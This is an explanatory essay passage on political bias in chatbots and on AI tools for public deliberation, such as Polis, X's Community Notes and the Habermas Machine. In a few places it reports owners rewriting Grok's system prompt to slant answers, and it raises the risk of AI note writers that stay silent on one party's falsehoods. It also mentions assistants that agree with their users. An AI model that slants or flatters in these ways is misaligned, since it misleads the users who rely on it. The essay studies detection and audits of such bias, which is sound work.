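An owner may only need to slant a model's answers on a few subjects, rather than give it a whole ideology. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 percent of its answers to the *Post*'s questions about American politics, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, and it was also the model most favourable to China. China's government cares much more about how a chatbot describes the Communist Party than about its opinion of the electoral college. An American owner who cared about one merger or one election could be just as selective. Hanania's argument that distortion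 ruins a model is therefore weakest for the few subjects an owner has most reason to distort.

Grok has contradicted Musk mainly on checkable facts, such as what a video shows. Convovo's results suggest that a chatbot can get such facts right and still give nearly all its votes to one party. Grok seems to have stayed independent because the methods xAI has used so far are crude, and better methods could change that.

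### What could restrain an owner

Competition gives companies some reason to be fair. In the study that supplied the *Post*'s questions, 10,000 Americans rated AI answers, and people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party. On the web, competition did little to restrain Musk. Similarweb estimates that X gets 4.5 billion visits a month and Bluesky gets 148 million. A chatbot is easier to leave than a social network, but users have to notice the bias first, and they need a better alternative. In the *Post*'s test, only Gemini usually gave both sides.

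Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an alternative. The developer can't secretly change copies people have already downloaded, and researchers can experiment on them, as Waight's team did with Llama. The web's closest equivalent was decentralised networks such as Mastodon, where anyone can run a server with its own rules. Zuckerman says people have talked about these networks more than they have used them, partly because they are confusing. Bluesky was meant to be decentralised too, but mostly runs on one company's servers.

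Open-weight models have a better chance, because a new company can build a simple app on one without persuading everyone's friends to join. But they are not necessarily less biased. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and anyone who builds on them inherits their bias about China unless they notice it and train it out.

Some companies also publish what their models are supposed to do. OpenAI and Anthropic have released long specifications, and xAI posts Grok's system prompts online. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tested a method for detecting hidden ideological instructions from a model's answers alone. The researchers rewrote Grok 4's published prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview, and their results suggest the method can detect such a change. That would help outsiders check whether a published prompt is complete. Twitter's rules were public too, so everyone could see that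 Musk had dropped the one on elections, but this didn't prevent him from dropping it.

Independent audits are easier with chatbots than with feeds. For the 2020 trials on Facebook, researchers needed Meta's cooperation, whereas anyone can put a question to a chatbot. The difficulty is agreeing on what to measure. Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded* gives one set of scores, and News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes an audit by the company Forum AI. With the two tests above, they give four different pictures of Grok:

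| Who ran the test | What it measured | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether a model treats opposing views alike | 96% even-handed |
| *The Washington Post* | Whose arguments appear in 30-word answers | Mostly left |
| Forum AI | Which way biased answers about the news lean | Mostly right |
| Convovo | Which candidate it picks when told to choose | 92% Republican |

The tests used different versions of Grok. They also define bias differently, so a company can usually find a test that makes it look good.

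### What capture would look like

A biased answer doesn't prove that anyone captured the model. GPT-6.1 Sol was even more one-sided than Grok in Convovo's test, and nobody has shown that OpenAI wanted it to be. Better evidence would be a change in a model's answers soon after its owner or a government asked for one, with no similar change in other companies' models:

effect = (after − before, this model) − (after − before, other models)

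Suppose a model gives right-leaning answers to 30 percent of a fixed set of questions, and to 45 percent two weeks later, after its owner complains. If other models go from 30 to 33 percent over the same two weeks, perhaps because of events in the news, about 12 points of the first model's 15-point rise remain unexplained.

Researchers can make this comparison only if they have been recording models' answers all along. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) questioned 12 models almost daily. A permanent version would need to cover the public apps as well as the developers' interfaces, in several languages and with search on and off. It should also include questions about the owners' interests, such as their lawsuits, other companies and the officials who regulate them, because an owner could slant those answers without shifting the model's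 score on a left–right test.

The Grok case from July 2025 already meets most of this standard. Musk complained in public, xAI changed the prompt, and the answers moved in the direction he wanted on most questions, while the version without the prompt stayed near neutral. Nobody has measured whether Grok users' opinions moved too. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to use Grok with or without xAI's prompt and surveying them for several months.

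## Do AI tools built for deliberation work?

Enríquez and colleagues hoped that tools built for deliberation would avoid many of social media's faults. Researchers have tested some of those tools in randomised trials, mostly with good results. Another, Community Notes, has run on X since 2021, and its notes work well when people see them. But X never shows most of the notes people write, and many of the rest appear too late.

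### Polis

Polis, the software that vTaiwan used, starts with a question from an organiser. Participants answer in short statements, then see other people's statements one at a time and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can add more statements but can't reply to anyone, which prevents most personal arguments.

The software treats each person's votes as a position on a map, puts people who vote alike close together, and divides the map into clusters. Then it looks for statements that every cluster supports. It uses ordinary statistics, not an LLM, and needs no information about anyone's party.

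Suppose 100 residents discuss a ride-hailing company, and their votes divide them into clusters of 80 and 20. A proposal to ban the company gets 95 percent support in the large cluster and 30 percent in the small one, or 82 percent overall. A proposal to make its drivers buy insurance gets 72 percent in the large cluster and 70 percent in the small one, or about 72 percent overall. An ordinary poll would rank the ban first. One simple way to reward support in both clusters is to multiply their percentages, which ranks the insurance rule first, with a score of 0.50 to the ban's 0.29.

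Polis is better at mapping opinions than at changing them. People can vote on fifty statements without giving any reasons, and in 2026 Tessler and colleagues noted that this format may miss the reasoning behind people's views. Polis also takes more work than it appears to. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that understanding the results of one discussion in depth typically takes dozens of hours. Organisers also have to recruit participants and persuade officials to use the results, so staff usually cost more than the technology. Many institutions therefore try such a tool once and stop.

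### How X decides which notes to show

Community Notes applies a similar idea to corrections. Volunteers rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the pilot version, set out the formula that predicts each rating:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the overall mood, or how readily people rate notes as helpful in general.
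- i_u is the rater's own generosity.
- i_n is how helpful the note is after allowing for everything else.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, without any information about the raters' politics. The scale it finds still closely matches the political left and right.

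In this invented example, μ is 0.3 and both raters are of average generosity, so i_u is 0. The left-wing rater's position is −1 and the right-wing rater's is 1.

| | i_n | f_n | Predicted rating, left | Predicted rating, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Neutral note | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

To appear on X, a note must have an i_n of at least 0.40 and pass some further checks. Only the neutral note qualifies. This would be true even if nine in ten raters were on the right, although the partisan note would then have the higher average rating (0.86 against 0.83).

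The method can also be used outside fact-checking. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project that used the same formula to find statements on which Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders agreed. But X's version places viewpoints on only one scale. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X is keeping it that way for now to avoid mistaking noise for real patterns. A note could therefore satisfy both left and right and still divide people by religion or nationality.

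The formula also favours notes with many ratings. The software assumes that a note is unhelpful until the ratings show otherwise, and Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculated that this is like starting every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note has k real ratings, they must exceed what its raters' generosity and viewpoints would predict by an average of:

0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k)

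With 10 ratings the note needs an average of 0.76, and with 100 it needs only 0.44. The rule stops a few friends from voting a note through, but it also holds back good notes that few people have rated. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had passed all the core model's other tests. A third of them had good enough ratings and only needed more ratings at the same level. Among the older notes in this group, 44 percent received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

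### Accurate but late

The notes that X shows are usually accurate, and they reduce the spread of misleading posts. One study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines found nearly all of them accurate, and others found that a note reduces resharing of a misleading post by 45 to 62 percent. However, Laprevotte reports that X shows only about 9 percent of notes, on average 26 hours after the post went up. Earlier research found that roughly 80 percent of a post's engagement usually came before its note appeared. Of the posts for which somebody proposed a note, 91 percent never showed one.

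Notes have a much smaller effect overall because they appear late and on few posts. If 80 percent of a post's spread happens before a note appears, and the note halves the rest, it prevents 10 percent of the total. If only 9 percent of posts with proposed notes have one shown, and all the posts are equally popular, notes prevent less than 1 percent of the set's total spread. The true figure may be higher, because popular posts attract more raters and some of the missing notes were wrong or unnecessary. But a study of the programme's gradual introduction found that it did little to reduce total engagement with misinformation.

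Meta adopted X's method in 2025 and has had similar trouble. It publishes 6 percent of proposed notes and has concluded that the system is too slow, and too easy to manipulate, to extend to more countries.

### What AI-written notes changed

Since September 2025, AI systems have also been writing notes on X, though people still rate the notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the programme for X's owner, reported in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that AI writers had helped to raise the daily number of notes that qualify to be shown by 86 percent in about a year. In June 2026 the company's own AI writer produced 52 percent of the notes shown while using 22 percent of all ratings. It saves raters' time partly by deleting its notes when early ratings suggest they won't qualify. Among posts with a note on display, 42 percent had helpful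 notes only from AI, so many of those posts might otherwise have gone uncorrected.

In an independent test, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same posts. On the scale from 0 to 1, left-leaning and neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher. So the AI notes gained support on one side without losing it on the other, which is enough to help them under X's formula.

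Yet X showed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute much of this gap to timing. Their AI writer had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes came later and collected fewer ratings. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes did slightly better than the human ones. X's own AI writer seems to have overcome much of this delay, since it now submits the first note on 60 percent of the posts where it competes with other writers.

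Writing notes faster doesn't remove the need to wait for raters. Laprevotte tested a different rule, which publishes a note if its ratings are stronger in every respect than those of several notes X has already shown. On ten months of past data, the rule would have added about 36,000 notes. A politically broader sample of raters found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule chose. But the notes that both rules chose would typically have appeared less than an hour earlier.

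The AI writer also gives X's owner more influence over corrections on the platform, because it runs on versions of Grok, whose answers Musk has changed before. Raters can reject a slanted note, but bias would be harder to catch if the model wrote no notes on one party's falsehoods. Outsiders could check which politicians' posts it tends to leave alone, since the company has published the writer's code and the notes and ratings are public.

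### The Habermas Machine

Polis and Community Notes choose among texts that people have submitted, whereas the Habermas Machine writes its own drafts and uses predicted votes to choose among them. In the trials, about five participants each wrote a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system might produce 32 drafts, and the participants then ranked the most promising ones. After they criticised the winner, the system wrote new drafts and they voted again. Each question took about 15 minutes.

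The Habermas Machine's voting rule compares drafts in pairs and counts only who prefers which, so nobody gains by exaggerating how much they dislike a draft. But if three members slightly prefer draft A to draft B, and the other two find A unacceptable, A still wins by three to two, even if all five could have accepted B. Polis's method would favour B. The Habermas Machine therefore depends on its drafts and the round of criticism to protect minorities.

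In practice, the group statements seem to have given minority opinions enough weight. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used software to place each opinion and each group statement on a line from one side of the question to the other. The minority made up 29 percent of a divided group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statement. That weight rose to 36 percent after participants criticised the first statement and it was revised.

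The first large trial of an AI mediator involved 5,734 people in Britain across all its experiments. One experiment compared the AI with human mediators in 75 groups of six. In each group, a randomly chosen member acted as the human mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. The others preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. Outside judges rated the AI's statements as clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no detectable advantage in fairness or in including the minority view. The human mediators were amateurs, and unlike the AI, they didn't get to revise their statements after criticism.

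The discussions also brought people closer to agreement. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages for and against a proposal, so a group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average, as if one group in five had moved from a three-to-two split to a four-to-one split. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. When people in other groups only read and rated one another's opinions, agreement didn't change.

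However, views also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's. The benefit may therefore come from having any good mediator, and the AI's main advantage may be that it takes seconds instead of minutes. That speed still matters to a government that can't afford hundreds of facilitators.

The researchers then held an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, which met for an hour a week for three weeks. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that bias in the AI's statements had caused the shifts. But the assembly had no expert witnesses and no time for fact-finding, so a group that started with a false belief could have ended up agreeing on it. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* called the statistics sound but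 argued that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation, which these groups had little chance to form.

### An AI that only asks questions

In a newer design, AI helps people prepare for a discussion but takes no part in it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three for *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, a project led by Manon Revel and others at Google DeepMind. Each group discussed one of three policies by text: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people on Medicaid to work, or letting police use live facial recognition.

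Before the discussion, some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them what they thought, what they knew for certain, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. It had instructions not to push them towards either side. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a third group watched an unrelated video.

The researchers scored the discussions on an index of how well participants gave reasons, respected counter-arguments and looked for agreement. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, so about 62 percent of them did better than the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups whose members had reflected alone. Reflecting alone was no better than watching the video. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

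One weakness is that the same LLM, Google's Gemma 4, acted as the chatbot and scored the discussions. People who had just talked to it may have picked up ways of arguing that it rates highly. The researchers compared its scores with another Google model's and had people check 108 messages, and they found good agreement. Scores from human judges who didn't know which groups had used the chatbot would be more convincing.

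The effects on attitudes were smaller and mostly temporary. Before the discussion, chatbot users rated their understanding of their opponents' reasons 0.16 SD higher than the video group did. Afterwards the difference was no longer significant, perhaps because the others had learned those reasons by talking to real opponents. People changed their minds by about the same amount in all three conditions, but more of the chatbot users' change came before the discussion.

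The researchers warn that ordinary assistants would not necessarily do this, since companies build them to answer questions. An assistant that tends to agree with its user might also make people more certain they are right before a discussion starts.

### Who would stay away

Everyone in these trials had already agreed to take part, so the results can't show whom an AI mediator would discourage. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, asked 1,850 Germans about discussions they might join. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, such as summarising arguments or translating. Three of the tasks, chosen at random, were assigned to AI and the other three to people.

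When AI rather than a human did the task, people's interest in joining the discussion fell by 0.30 points (about 0.15 SD), and their rating of its quality fell by 0.29 points (about 0.22 SD). People who saw few benefits or serious risks in AI were less willing to join, while willingness barely changed among those who saw great benefits and few risks, or who thought AI could have a personality. Respondents were especially wary of AI that summarises and organises arguments, which many researchers consider its most useful job, but they minded AI fact-checking no more than human fact-checking.

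This is a small effect on an answer to a hypothetical question, and people may come to like an AI mediator once they have used one. Many people who tried the Habermas Machine said they liked the process. But people have to decide whether to join before they have tried it. If people sceptical of AI don't join, the mediator will fairly summarise the views of an unrepresentative group, which would be especially misleading if the subject were AI itself. People who were interested in politics and enjoyed thinking hard were also keener to join, regardless of who or what ran the discussion, as Karpf would have predicted.

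### What governments have used

Governments mostly use AI to process what citizens tell them, and seldom to help citizens talk to one another. The OECD, a group of mainly rich democracies, and a German foundation studied 50 cases from 22 countries. Of the nine uses they identified, the most common were analysing contributions, answering people's questions and translating, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026).

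In 2024, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse written responses to a consultation in Cambridge, England. The same year, more than 18,000 people used Polis in a national discussion run by Sitra, Finland's innovation agency. That is far more people than any citizens' assembly could hold, but only about 0.3 percent of Finns.

These cases show that the tools can save work and operate at a large scale. But the cases all come from places that adopted AI, so they can't show how often such projects fail. Saving time on analysis also doesn't show that anyone acted on the results.

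Two American examples have the same limitation, because Weinberg does not say what either government decided or whether the responses affected the decision. California's state government launched an online programme, Engaged California, which first asked residents how to rebuild after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. The city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a bitterly disputed land-use question. Weinberg presents both as consultation on a scale that officials could not have managed before.

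Governments could make it much easier to judge whether a consultation changed their decision by publishing the decision they expect to make before they consult anyone. Fort Collins, for instance, could have recorded each councillor's preferred plan in advance, then listed every later change and the responses that prompted it. Without such a record, it is hard to tell whether a council that adopts a popular plan had intended to do so all along.

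### Testing the tools under pressure

The trials of the Habermas Machine and the reflection chatbot took place in much easier conditions than political debate on the web does. Most participants were paid volunteers from research panels, who talked in groups of three to five. No policy depended on what they wrote, so they had nothing to gain by lying.

Community Notes lacks these advantages. About 1.5 million people have rated notes, and some of them badly want a particular correction to disappear. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated minority of 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress helpful notes, and other work showing that accounts can pretend to represent opposite sides. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes X's defences, which include software that detects groups of raters acting together and a waiting period that gathers more ratings before a note appears. These precautions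 add to the delay. An AI mediator in a real dispute would probably need similar protection, and might lose some of the speed that makes it attractive.

A city could find out who takes part unpaid by sending invitations to randomly chosen residents. It would vary whether the letters offered payment and whether they promised a human or an AI facilitator, then compare the people who came with the city's population. This would also show whether the German sceptics' reluctance carries over to a real invitation.

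Researchers would need to try an AI mediator on about a thousand people to learn whether it works with large groups. Tessler and colleagues concede that human mediators can compete with AI in groups of five, and their proposal to combine small groups' statements in stages remains untested. Researchers could survey the thousand people first, run both the staged method and a single summary, and compare which views held by 5 or 10 percent survived in each. They should also ask the people in those minorities whether they recognise their views in the final text.

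Cheating needs a separate trial, because the Habermas Machine relies on people giving their real opinions. Researchers could secretly offer some members of each group a bonus for moving the final statement in a chosen direction, and let them practise over several rounds. One tactic might be to criticise strongly, since the criticisms raised the minority's weight above its share of the group. The trial should also include fake participants. On Polis, a few hundred fake accounts that voted alike could form their own cluster, and then no statement they rejected would count as common ground.

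A decision that matters is the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. A city with money for local improvements could choose some neighbourhoods at random and let a mediated group in each decide how to spend its share. In other neighbourhoods, a similar group would only advise the council, and in the rest the council would decide as usual. If more people took part when the group's decision was binding, that would suggest that earlier platforms attracted few people because they had no power. The researchers would also need to check whether people became less honest or less willing to compromise when money was involved. They should record what the city built and follow the neighbourhoods for several years, because problems can take time to appear. A short trial of Santa Monica's network, for example, might have ended before the discussions turned hostile.
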